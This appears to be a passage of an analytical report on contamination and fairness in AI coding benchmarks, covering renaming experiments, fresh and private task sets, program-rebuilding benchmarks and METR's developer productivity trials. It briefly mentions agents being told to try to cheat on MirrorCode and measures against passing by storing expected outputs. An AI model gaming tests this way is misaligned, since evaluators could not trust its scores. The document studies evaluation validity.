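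The researchers changed Verified tasks in four ways. A model reworded the issue. A program renamed the project's files, classes and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite` everywhere. Another program reordered the functions within files. A model also rewrote the code near the bug so that it looked different but behaved the same and still had the bug. A translation layer between the agent and the real repository applied the new names, converting file contents on the way to the agent and commands on the way back.

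| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original score) | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Wording | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Names | −7.4 | −6.4 | −6.0 |
| Order within files | −1.6 | −3.4 | −0.8 |
| Code | −1.2 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| All four | −8.4 | −11.2 | −6.0 |

A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, lost 14.4 points with all four changes. The researchers ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization, so the top of the 6.0-to-14.4 range comes from a selected set of tasks.

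Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. But it covered the whole project, while the reordering and rewriting affected only the files or code that the gold patch concerns. The results therefore don't show that models rely more on names than on code in general.

Before these runs, the researchers had questioned each model about the tasks without showing it the repository. People judged that on more than 65% of tasks each model revealed something it had not been told, and that on more than 18% it revealed concrete details of the patch or the tests. Naming an affected file was enough to count towards the 65%, and models can often do that for projects outside SWE-bench too. The 18% figure is therefore better evidence of memory, although some patches are short enough to guess.

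With the new names, agents spent more than 80% of their extra actions finding and understanding code. One Django task was to stop the framework from overwriting a display method that the user had written. With the original names, the agent searched for `get_.*_display`, found the two relevant files immediately and finished in 37 actions. With the new names, it listed directories, searched source and test files and built a small example to confirm which code was responsible. It submitted the same patch after 217 actions. Agents could take at most 250 actions, so scores may have fallen partly because some agents reached the limit before they found the fix.

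### Whether new names make a task harder

A programmer who has never used Django can still guess that a `QuerySet` relates to database queries, but the new name `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting. The new names are plausible but misleading, so even a model with no memory of Django might do worse with them. If so, part of the drop in score is not due to contamination.

*When Names Disappear* (2025) supports this explanation. It removed meaningful names from programs and asked models to predict the programs' output. Accuracy usually fell, although the names have no effect on the output. Even this result is ambiguous, because familiar names could also help a model recall a program it has seen.

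Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *ALIAS*, separated the two explanations by controlling what the models had seen. They used 111 tasks in TLA+, a language engineers use to describe how a system should behave so that a program can check the design for errors. Like Singh, they split the tasks in half and trained two copies of each model, one on each half. Then they replaced every name in the tasks with a random one and tested both copies on the original and renamed versions.

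On tasks that a copy had *not* trained on, new names can't have disrupted any memory from that training. They still cost Qwen2.5-Coder-14B 4.9 points (95% interval 2.0 to 8.4). For Gemma 4 31B the cost was 1.3 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 4.9. The contribution of memory is the extra loss on tasks that a copy had trained on:

(original − renamed) on seen tasks − (original − renamed) on unseen tasks

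This came to 3.3 points for Qwen and 3.6 for Gemma, and both intervals include zero. If these estimates are accurate, about 60% of Qwen's loss on seen tasks and about a quarter of Gemma's would have occurred without any memory of those tasks.

The drop from new names is large enough to matter for the SWE-bench result. Pass rates in this experiment were between 7% and 23%, so 4.9 points is at least a fifth of Qwen's score. With all four changes, the models in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* lost between 8% and 25% of their scores. But random strings such as `Octvcq` are probably harder to work with than `LedgerSuite`, and all of Bisharat and colleagues' copies had also trained on 292 other tasks with ordinary names. Qwen may therefore have lost more than a stronger model would with plausible names.

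Renaming can also lower a score for a reason unrelated to how well a model understands the code. One task describes a barrier, a point at which several processes wait until all have arrived. The benchmark's checker looks for a property called `TypeOK`, a conventional name that the task description never mentions. In the renamed version it looks for `Octvcq`, which no model could guess. All five of Claude Opus 4.8's answers to the renamed task failed, even though they described the system correctly.

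Across the 90 tasks that could be graded both ways, Opus 4.8's score fell from 31.8% to 21.3% when the checker required exact names. When the checker compared only behaviour, the score fell from 38.4% to 35.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-5's score fell by 2.4 points when exact names were required and not at all when only behaviour was compared.

Some tests in SWE-bench Verified have the same weakness, including one that requires a helper called `get_annotation`. If every name around it has changed, a model that guesses the name from the project's style will tend to choose a different one. The translation layer does not correct the guess, because it converts back only names it has already shown the agent. Nobody has measured how many of the lost tasks failed for this reason. A fair experiment would exclude tasks whose tests depend on a name that the issue does not give.

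### The control on newer tasks

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* tests the rival explanation with 110 tasks that GPT-5.4-mini could not have seen, because they are newer than the model. The tasks come from SWE-rebench, a benchmark of recent issues. The model scored 17.27% both with the original repositories and with all four changes. The paper concludes that the changes don't make tasks harder to solve.

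That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The score corresponds to 19 solved tasks out of 110. On Verified, the same model had lost 24% of its score, and a proportional fall here would mean four or five fewer solved tasks, or about 4 points. If a tenth of the tasks had different outcomes in two runs, which would not be unusual, the difference between the scores would have a margin of error of about 6 points. The control is therefore compatible with either no effect or one as large as on Verified. It also covers only one model, which already fails five tasks in six, so its score has little room to fall.

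The number of actions is more informative. On Verified, the changes made GPT-5.4-mini take 76% more actions and read more than three times as many tokens. On the newer tasks, it took 8% more actions and read 22% more tokens. If the new names were only confusing, they should have slowed the agent about as much on the newer tasks. This is good evidence that the agents relied on familiarity with the Verified projects, but they could have known Django's files and classes without remembering a particular fix.

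Renaming could also leave some of the effect of memory in place. A model may still recognise Django from the structure of its code, and a remembered repair may still work after every function is renamed. The falls of 6.0 to 14.4 points are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much contamination has raised these scores.

### Other changes and other readings

Other studies have found similar drops but explained them differently. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made Verified's repositories harder to follow without changing what the programs do. They routed imports through chains of four files, placed decoys next to the file containing the bug, and moved constants out of the code into separate files. The average score of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, with relative losses ranging from 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 53% for GPT-4.1.

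Li and colleagues attribute this to weak reasoning across files rather than memory. Their explanation is plausible because decoys and long import chains would slow down a person too. But models saw the original layout in training, so the experiment can't rule out memory as a cause, just as the renaming experiment can't rule out the loss of meaningful names.

De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) used gentler changes in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*. They replaced names in Java programs with synonyms and rearranged the code in ways that people had rated as natural. Seven models did worse on the altered versions of Defects4J, an old and widely copied collection of bugs, with average drops between 4.1% and 16.0%. The drops were smaller on GitBug-Java, a collection of bugs from 2023.

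They also measured how predictable each model found the original code, a rough sign that it had seen the code before. Scores fell more on code that the models found more predictable. We would expect this pattern if the models remembered the code, and synonyms remove less meaning than random strings do. However, conventional code is predictable even to a model that has never seen it. Some of the models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also came out long after 2023 and could have trained on the newer bugs too.

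*Saving SWE-Bench*, by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, also mutated tasks, but to make them more like realistic use of an agent, according to *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Such changes can alter how much an agent has to work out for itself, so a lower score would mainly be evidence about whether the benchmark resembles real requests. Adding that drop to the one from new names would wrongly treat both as measures of contamination.

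| Design | What differs between the two scores | What the difference can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude flagged tasks | The tasks | Exposure, and any difference in difficulty |
| Train copies with and without the answers | The training data | The effect of that exposure on that model |
| Alter the tasks for an existing model | Names, wording or structure | Lost memory, lost meaning, stricter grading and errors in the alteration |
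| Alter the tasks for copies with known exposure | The training data and the tasks | Memory and the cost of the alteration, as separate estimates |

The experiments that best isolate the effect of exposure use small models and artificial conditions, while those that test commercial models on real repositories don't separate exposure from other causes. Together they make it likely that familiarity raises some SWE-bench scores by a few points, but no published experiment has measured the increase for a particular frontier model.

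### When practice counts as skill

Programmers also learn by solving similar problems, and few people would accuse someone who has written many sorting functions of cheating on a sorting exercise. Whether a model's gain from similar problems counts as inflation depends on what people want the score to predict.

Olmo 3 gained 16.6 points from exact copies of MBPP problems, but only 2.4 points on the other half of the benchmark. Nearly all of the gain is therefore inflation and wouldn't help a developer with a new problem. Remembering the exact words of scikit-learn's deprecation warning is an even clearer case of inflation, since that knowledge has no use outside that one test.

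The gain from new versions of the problems is different because it extended to the other half of MBPP and to HumanEval, which suggests that Olmo became better at writing short Python functions. Calling that inflation would mislead someone who wants a model for that task. The word would be reasonable if a company presented the higher score as evidence of better programming in general, because practice on beginners' exercises may not help a model work on a large project.

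A model's familiarity with a project can be a useful skill for one user but make the score misleadingly high for another. A model that knows where Django keeps its display methods saves a Django developer time, because the developer's own code uses the same names, such as `QuerySet`. That knowledge doesn't help a bank with 20 years of private code. Because so many of SWE-bench Verified's tasks come from Django, the bank should expect worse performance than the score suggests, even if the model has never seen any of the gold patches.

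Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the objection that developers may now want to include every common task in the training data, which would make a model useful even if it never learned to handle unfamiliar ones. They accept this aim as valid but want developers to state it, because a benchmark score traditionally describes performance on problems outside the training data. They also warn against reading their results as debunking what models can do.

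Practice becomes a bigger problem when people compare models. If one company has trained its model on thousands of tasks that resemble SWE-bench and another has not, the first model may lead on the benchmark but trail on everything else. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field next to each score. A rise on only one of them suggests narrow practice rather than a broader skill. The model must be able to show improvement on the second benchmark. Their own control for the murder mysteries did not meet this requirement, since Olmo scored 28% on it and random guessing would give about 24%.

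Laboratories could estimate the effect of exposure without training a second model. *Train Once, Answer All* inserted the answers to different groups of questions different numbers of times within one training run. A laboratory could do the reverse by choosing half of a benchmark's tasks at random and removing from the training data everything that reveals their fixes, including later versions of the projects. Because the split is random, the two halves should be about equally hard. But with 500 tasks and a score near 80%, the difference between the halves' scores would have a margin of error of about 7 points, so a single benchmark of that size could reveal only a large effect.

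## New, private and commissioned tasks

Nobody can reliably remove a benchmark's answers from a model that has trained on them. Evaluators can instead use tasks that are unlikely to be in the model's training data: issues newer than that data, a company's private code, or tasks written for the test.

### Tasks newer than the model

A model can't have trained on an answer published after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. LiveCodeBench, released in 2024, relies on this by using programming contest problems, which all have publication dates. As Ganhotra notes, it collects problems in time-stamped windows, so an evaluator can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its cutoff. LiveCodeBench reports that one DeepSeek model did much worse on problems that the practice site LeetCode had published after August 2023, shortly before the model's release,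 while several other models' scores stayed fairly steady.

The other models matter because a score can also fall when later problems are harder. An evaluator can estimate that effect with a control model that is too old to have seen either set:

effect of exposure ≈ (old score − new score) for the tested model − (old score − new score) for the control model

Suppose the tested model's score falls from 60% to 45% and the control model's from 40% to 32%. The estimated effect of exposure is 15 − 8, or 7 points. But this assumes that harder problems lower both scores by the same number of points. If they lower both by a fifth instead, difficulty alone would bring the tested model down to 48%, and exposure would account for only 3 points.

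In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to GitHub issues. They started from about 450,000 pull requests and had a language model work out how to install each project. After checking the tests much as SWE-bench does, they had 21,336 tasks, mainly for training agents, and chose 294 for a benchmark.

GPT-4.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks from January 2025 and 26.7% of those from March and April. Chance is a more likely explanation for the drop than contamination or harder tasks. The published percentages imply that the sets had 117 and 105 tasks, so the 4.4-point drop has a margin of error of about ten points. The model came out in mid-April, after all the January tasks, but OpenAI gives its knowledge cutoff as June 2024, which is earlier than both sets. The later tasks do not seem to have been harder in general, since four models released in 2024 scored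 0.5 to 3.0 points higher on them.

Badertdinov and colleagues found larger gaps between SWE-bench Verified and the March–April tasks. DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 39.7% on Verified and 21.3% on the newer tasks, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 18.1% and 11.2%. They suggest that contamination may have inflated some of the Verified scores. However, people had removed many unclear and unfair tasks from Verified, while SWE-rebench relies on automatic checks, which its creators expect to lower scores. The model they trained to flag unclear issues agreed with people's labels 79% of the time, the same as if it had given every issue the more common label.

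More recent results show how much a score can change for reasons unrelated to exposure. The January figures below come from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* and the February figures from the SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard.

| Model | January 2026 tasks | February 2026 tasks | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.9% | 65.3% | 12.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 60.0% | 12.9 |
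| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | 20.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 41.3% | 58.7% | 17.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | 20.6 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was on the leaderboard by October 2025, so it can't have trained on either month's tasks. Its score still rose by 12.9 points. Besides collecting new tasks, the SWE-rebench team had removed an 80-step limit, dropped worked examples from the instructions, and started giving models the names of functions that some tests call. The scores don't separate the effects of these changes.

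The February ranking is also imprecise, because sixteen systems are within seven points of the top score and, with only 57 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about 12 points. The leaderboard lists an error of 0.66 points for Opus 4.6, but this covers only variation between runs on the same tasks. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, the team has since moved to larger batches, starting with 110 tasks from March to May 2026. That would reduce the margin to about nine points.

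### How new tasks grow old

Each batch of tasks stays new only until developers train their next models. Harbor offers 860 of the SWE-rebench leaderboard's tasks for download with working environments, so anyone can check them or train on them. SWE-bench-Live (2025), a similar project that planned monthly updates, had 1,565 tasks by June 2025, and a model trained since then may have seen them all. SWE-rebench flags this risk by marking results in red when a model came out after some of the tasks it attempted.

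Dates can't rule out contamination of the benchmark in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026). Only one of its 4,404 distinct requests is newer than the earliest training cutoff among the models compared, and none is newer than the other cutoffs. The researchers gave Claude Fable 5 the first 40% of each block of changed code and checked whether it could continue the block almost word for word. It did so for 15.1% of the benchmark's blocks and 14.5% of other pre-cutoff blocks from the same projects. The similar rates suggest that the model had learned the projects' code generally rather than the benchmark specifically. If tested on a new issue from one of these projects, the model could not recall the fix from training, but it would still be familiar with the code.

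The answer to a new task is also usually online by the time agents are tested, because the benchmark needs the human fix to build its tests. SWE-rebench turns off web search for Claude Code and Codex. It could not do so for another agent, Junie, so the team checked by hand that Junie had not relied on web pages outside the task's original GitHub repository, which itself contains the fix.

### Private code

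Code that was never public gives better protection against contamination. Scale Labs publishes models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro's private start-up tasks, but not the code. The held-out tasks are less well protected because they come from open-source projects. AI developers can't train on the test itself without knowing which tasks Scale chose, but they may well have trained on the projects and their fixes.

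Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark made entirely from code licensed from companies. One task concerns a billing service that has stopped charging tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service, and some collect nothing. Some customers are exempt regardless of the business. The agent's fix must handle these cases, report addresses that the tax service rejects without blocking the invoice, and later file each settled sale under its invoice number. The instructions fit in one paragraph, so the agent must find most of the details in the code and the connected services.

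Specific Labs tested eight pairings of model and harness, running each eight times on ten tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code came first with 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI with 33.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 16.2%. In the same month, the testing company Vals AI listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

Contamination probably explains only a small part of that 80-point difference. Most Verified tasks are short bug fixes in well-known libraries, while the Real-SWE tasks can involve several services and business rules specific to one company. Flaws in the benchmark could also account for some of the failures. Specific Labs requires that anything the grader checks be stated or reasonably discoverable, but it describes its instructions as slightly underspecified, and outsiders can't examine the grader.

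### Why 640 runs say little about the next task

Real-SWE's results rest on 640 runs, which sounds like a lot of evidence. But each model attempted only ten tasks. With T tasks and r runs of each, the standard error of a score is

√(B / T + W / (T × r))

where B is the variance in success rates between tasks and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs reduce only the part that contains W.

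For a score of 38.8%, the two variances add up to about 0.24. If each makes up half of that, the margins of error are as follows:

| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Margin of error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 80 | 23 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 21 |
| 40 | 2 | 80 | 13 |
| 80 | 1 | 80 | 11 |

Real-SWE ran each model eight times on each of ten tasks, or 80 runs per model. Increasing that to 1,000 runs on the same ten tasks would hardly reduce the margin of error, but spreading the 80 runs over 80 tasks would halve it.

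Fable 5.1 passed 31 of its 80 runs and GPT-6 Astra passed 27. That four-run difference could easily come from a single task that suits one of the models. If an eleventh task were added, Fable 5.1's score would rise from 39% to 44% if it passed all eight runs and fall to 35% if it failed them all. The results are reasonable evidence that these models fail often on this kind of work, but not that Fable 5.1 is the best choice for it.

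### Sending private code to a model

Private code is much less exposed than public code, but its owner can't prove that no model has been trained on it. An evaluator who tests a commercial model on private code normally has to send the code to the company that runs the model. A contract can forbid the company from training on the code, but readers can't check whether it complied. Programmers at the firm that owns the code may also have already sent parts of it to an AI company while using a coding assistant.

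Trust matters less when the owner of a test is also the one using the results. Databricks (2026) tests coding agents on its own code base of several million lines to decide how to spend its engineering budget, so it has good reason to make the test fair and doesn't need to convince anyone else. Because the test uses Databricks' own code, the results are only a rough guide for a company with different code.

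### Tasks written for the test

Commissioned tasks avoid another weakness of GitHub issues, whose solutions existed before the benchmark did. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), practising engineers wrote 100 change requests for 87 open-source projects, along with previously unpublished reference solutions. The median request is only 148 words long, but the median solution changes 471 lines.

Pigott checked each grader before using it. The reference solution had to score 1.0, while the untouched project and a change with no effect both had to score 0. Nearly half of the tasks also include alternative, lazy and adversarial patches that the grader must classify correctly, which tests for both false fails and false passes.

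Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Claude Fable 5.1 followed with 46.5%. Pigott chose the final tasks because they were difficult for current frontier models, so the scores probably understate how well those models would do on a typical request from the same engineers. The selection may also have affected the ranking if it depended on some models more than others.

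The new solutions are written for existing projects, so models can still use what they learned about the code in training. Writing tasks also takes a lot of work. Maintainers spent at least 6,000 hours in total on FrontierCode's unpublished tasks.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to write an entire program. It receives the user documentation for an existing program and a working copy that it can run but not read. It writes a replacement in any language, without internet access. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg.

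Another agent wrote the hidden tests by running the original program on many inputs and recording its output. A replacement passes a test if it behaves the same way, however its code is written, so the tests can't require a particular function name, as the pylint task's tests did.

It does not rule out every overly strict test. A program's exact spacing or error messages may be accidents that no user cares about, yet a replacement has to reproduce them. Yang and colleagues answer that the agent can run the original to see what it does. They also checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option. This is a good defence against the charge of unfairness, but the agent still has to think of the right inputs to try, and the median task has 770 tests. If a replacement had an independent 99.9% chance of passing each test, it would pass all 770 only 46% of the time.

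Yang and colleagues tested nine models, and none solved any of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks. A few days later, the ProgramBench (2026) leaderboard listed GPT-5.5 with one task solved (0.5%) and 13.5% of tasks almost solved.

Behavioural tests also don't assess how the code is written. Among replacements that passed at least three quarters of their tests, the median had 1,173 lines in three files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the originals. The tests don't measure speed or memory use either. A maintainer might reject many of these programs even if they passed every test.

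### Almost solved

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* has a similar design but gives agents more help and far more time. Agents receive example inputs and can score their work against some of the tests as they work. Epoch AI hides 34% of the tests on average, so that an agent can't pass by storing a table of expected outputs. The final program runs on a separate machine without the original program, so it can't call the original. Epoch AI also told agents to try to cheat, and none succeeded.

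At launch, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

The same model solved no tasks on ProgramBench. The programs differ, but the test conditions probably matter a great deal too. Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per task on ProgramBench, compared with $251 over 14 hours on one MirrorCode program, the bioinformatics toolkit gotree. ProgramBench's six-hour limit was rarely the obstacle, since agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of runs. Without any tests to run, they may have been unable to detect how much was missing.

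Epoch AI writes that Opus 4.7 "solved" gotree, a task it estimates would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The model's best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one unusual case in a command for editing dates. MirrorCode requires every test to pass, so the task is unsolved by its own rule. Epoch AI explains this in a note and calls the result near-perfect, which seems fair. The result also suggests that an all-or-nothing score can hide most of what a model has achieved on programs of this size.

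Partial scores can mislead because they depend on how the tests divide up the work. If 300 tests check one feature and three check another, a model can score 99% without implementing the second feature. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* lists duplicated tests among the faults its team set out to fix, along with poor environments, loopholes and unfair requirements. Five models wrote the tests for its 50 unpublished tasks in up to 15 independent attempts. Repeated checks were then removed, and people made the final decisions.

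### Stating every requirement

E2E-SWE addresses fairness more directly. Its engineers wrote the hidden tests first, then a specification that covers everything the tests check. The agent doesn't have to discover any requirements, so a failure is better evidence that it could not write the program. Ding and colleagues report pass rates from 11.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 67.7% for Claude Opus 5. On an earlier benchmark that graded new programs with the original projects' tests, most of the same models scored around 10%.

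Ding and colleagues also had a model judge examine the failures in 744 attempts. In 29 attempts, it attributed at least one failed test to the task, and 16 of these programs would otherwise have passed. By that count, E2E-SWE's tests wrongly rejected about 4% of correct programs, compared with Datacurve's estimate of 24% for SWE-Bench Pro. However, the judge was Claude Opus 5, which was also the top-scoring model, and it did not check for incorrect programs that had passed.

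All of these rebuilding tasks use public programs, so models may still remember the original code. Yang and colleagues tested for this by making models write in a different language from the original. Two Claude models did worse, as expected if they had been recalling code, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%. The result is hard to interpret because the change also pushed models towards Python, which may have suited some of them better.

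A written specification can be enough for a model to recall code it has read, as Claude Fable 5's copying on E2E-SWE shows. Vetto argues that a model may have read a program's code and be unable to recall it from a description of what the program does, which is sometimes true. Epoch AI offers better evidence for MirrorCode, where models rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some that they had memorised. Epoch AI does not rule out that memory helped.

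### What publication and secrecy each cost

Most of the known faults in coding benchmarks are in public ones, partly because outsiders can examine them. OpenAI could estimate that 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken because it had the task descriptions and tests. Nobody outside Scale can do the same for the 276 private tasks. If a private benchmark has no reported faults, it may be well made, or nobody may have checked it critically.

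Publishing tasks also lets developers train on them or on similar ones. Badertdinov and colleagues released their tasks for training, Yang and colleagues note that their method can produce training data, and Vetto recommends program rebuilding as training for models. A model's score on a new task in a familiar format may then reflect practice as well as general ability.

Laboratories' internal benchmarks are the most secret. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. As Ganhotra points out, the company published nothing about the benchmark's contents or how it checked them, and gave no results for other companies' models. Readers don't know how many tasks there are. If each model ran once and only the total scores are known, it would take about 750 tasks to show that a 4.6-point gap is more than chance.

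Anthropic reported an internal coding evaluation for Claude Opus 4.7 and compared the model only with its predecessor. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, featured scores on its own CursorBench when it launched its Composer 2.5 model. These tests may be excellent, and their secrecy keeps them out of other companies' training data. But each company benefits from a high score and can choose which internal results to publish. If a company ran ten internal benchmarks and reported only the two that improved most, readers would be misled even though both scores were accurate.

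Other benchmark owners can also have commercial interests, as Datacurve and Cognition do. Public tasks let readers check whether such interests affected the results.

### Ganhotra's audit trail

In an essay of November 2026, accepted by the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra proposes a rule: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every published score should come with a record of

- how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed
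- which names or other details the tests require without the description mentioning them
- what the owner did to limit leakage
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner tasks, if some are cleaner than others.

He wants the same standard for laboratories' internal benchmarks. His example is an engineering director who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The director doesn't learn that the model may have seen some of the answers, or that some tests checked for things that weren't in the task description.

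Such a record would have been useful after OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro. If each task had been labeled as broken or not, anyone who had kept a model's result on each task could have recalculated its score in minutes without the broken tasks.

A thorough audit costs money, which could discourage universities and small groups from making benchmarks. But auditing tasks costs much less than writing good ones. Dan and colleagues' work on SWE-Bench Pro took under an hour for each task they repaired or removed, compared with over 40 hours to write each FrontierCode task. Owners who can't afford a full audit could review a random sample of tasks and report the share with faults. A sample of 100 would estimate that share to within about ten percentage points.

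A more serious difficulty is that publishing a task's hidden requirements can leak them to models. For example, a note that pylint's tests require a function called `get_annotation` would let any model that had read it pass an otherwise unfair task. Benchmark owners can avoid this by publishing only the number of tasks with hidden requirements while the benchmark is in use, and the details once they retire it. Better still, they could add the missing requirement to the task description or drop the task.

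Neither answer solves the problem of trust. If a laboratory writes the audit trail for its own secret benchmark, readers have more information but must still trust the laboratory to report it accurately. They could catch some implausible claims, such as one based on a small gap on very few tasks, but not a false account of how the tasks were reviewed.

### Outside custodians and staged release

An outside organisation could hold the tasks, run every model under the same conditions and publish the results. It could also let independent engineers audit the tasks under a confidentiality agreement. Scale already runs models on its private tasks, and Epoch AI keeps three of MirrorCode's 25 programs private. An organisation that doesn't sell models has less reason to favour one company, though it may depend on the industry for money or early access to models. The organisation would still have to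 send the tasks to each model's developer, unless the developer allowed the model to run on the organisation's machines.

Releasing a benchmark in stages lets outsiders check some tasks for faults while the rest stay private. Pigott published 24 of ExpertCrowd-SWE's 100 tasks with their graders and held back the other 76. If the 24 were chosen at random, the rest probably have a similar share of faults. A model that does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones may have trained on them, but with so few public tasks, the gap would have to exceed about 20 points to stand out from chance. MirrorCode has only three private programs, too few for this comparison to be useful.

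Owners could also publish each batch in full when they replace it. Researchers could then check old scores and recalculate them without the faulty tasks, while new models would be tested on unpublished tasks. To show that they had not altered the old tasks, owners could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the files, when they first use each batch. The main expense is writing new batches for as long as the benchmark is in use. That expense seems justified for a benchmark that affects purchases or safety decisions, and several companies could share it by jointly funding a custodian.

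## Trials and measurements in real work

Even on fair, unseen tasks, a pass rate does not measure how many hours a model would save or whether it could finish a client's job alone. Some researchers measure these outcomes directly. They time people working with and without AI, give agents jobs that professionals were paid to do, or track how much of an organisation's own work its agents complete. Most of these methods reintroduce human judgement, because someone has to decide when the work is good enough.

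### Timing developers on their own projects

In a randomised trial using the AI tools of February to June 2025, METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they already contributed to (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers averaged five years' experience on their project, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

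Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. One task was to fix a function in the library stdlib that treated every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI or 45 minutes with it. The coin flip ruled out AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

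Forecasts for single tasks can be that far off, so the trial relies on averages over 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The effect of allowing AI is

S = average time with AI allowed / average time without AI − 1

Becker and colleagues estimated that developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw average times differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the forecasts, and the 19% estimate corrects for this.

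The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long, so their mistake was specifically about how AI affected their speed. No developer did the same task both with and without AI, so they had no direct comparison to learn from. Economists and machine-learning experts were even further off, predicting reductions of 39% and 38%.

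The recorded time included time spent on any changes that a project's reviewer requested, so the trial measured how long it takes to produce work that both the developer and the project accept. The models in METR's maintainer review, by contrast, had only one attempt. Developers reported their own times, but the researchers could check some of them against screen recordings.

The recordings also show that when AI was allowed, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but spent 9% of it reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

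Most developers used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, on code they knew extremely well. Becker and colleagues found evidence that this familiarity and the size of the projects both contributed to the slowdown, so the same tools could have helped a newcomer or someone starting a small project. The trial is good evidence that AI tools were not yet saving these experts time in early 2025, despite higher benchmark scores, but it doesn't show whether the models of late 2026 would.

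The trial was also expensive for its precision. Tasks took two hours on average, and paying the developers cost about $74,000, but the confidence interval was 37 percentage points wide. Halving that width would take roughly four times as many tasks.

### When developers won't work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. When AI was allowed, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the new recruits (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect on task time.

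METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Holding back a few such tasks can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial measures no saving. Even if the task is included, a regression like the one in METR's first trial would estimate a saving of about 21%, because it averages proportional changes, giving long and short tasks equal weight.

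METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made more developers unwilling to take part. Some didn't finish the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they had trouble reporting how long a task took.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time saved because of the selection problem. But some developers said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions. If the AI-assisted work was worse, fixing it later may take up part of the time saved.

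The change between the two trials is more informative than the second trial's estimates. The first result and the returning developers' result differ by more than two standard errors if they are treated as independent, so chance is unlikely to explain the change. Selection is also unlikely to explain it, since it should have made the later tools look less useful. But six of the original 16 developers did not take part again, and the data are too weak to show how large the improvement was.

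Each of the new designs METR is considering has a drawback. If researchers set the tasks, developers can't withhold any, but the work is less like their normal job. If each developer works either entirely with AI or entirely without it, nobody can choose tasks to suit the condition, but people who depend on AI become even harder to recruit and the results are less precise. Shorter experiments with higher pay might keep more people in the study, but each hour would cost more.

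### Counting output and asking workers

Companies can gather far more data by counting finished work than by timing it. Three field experiments with 4,867 developers found that AI assistance increased completed tasks by 26%, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). Becker and colleagues object that AI can raise such counts without making anyone more productive, for instance if developers split the same work into smaller pieces.

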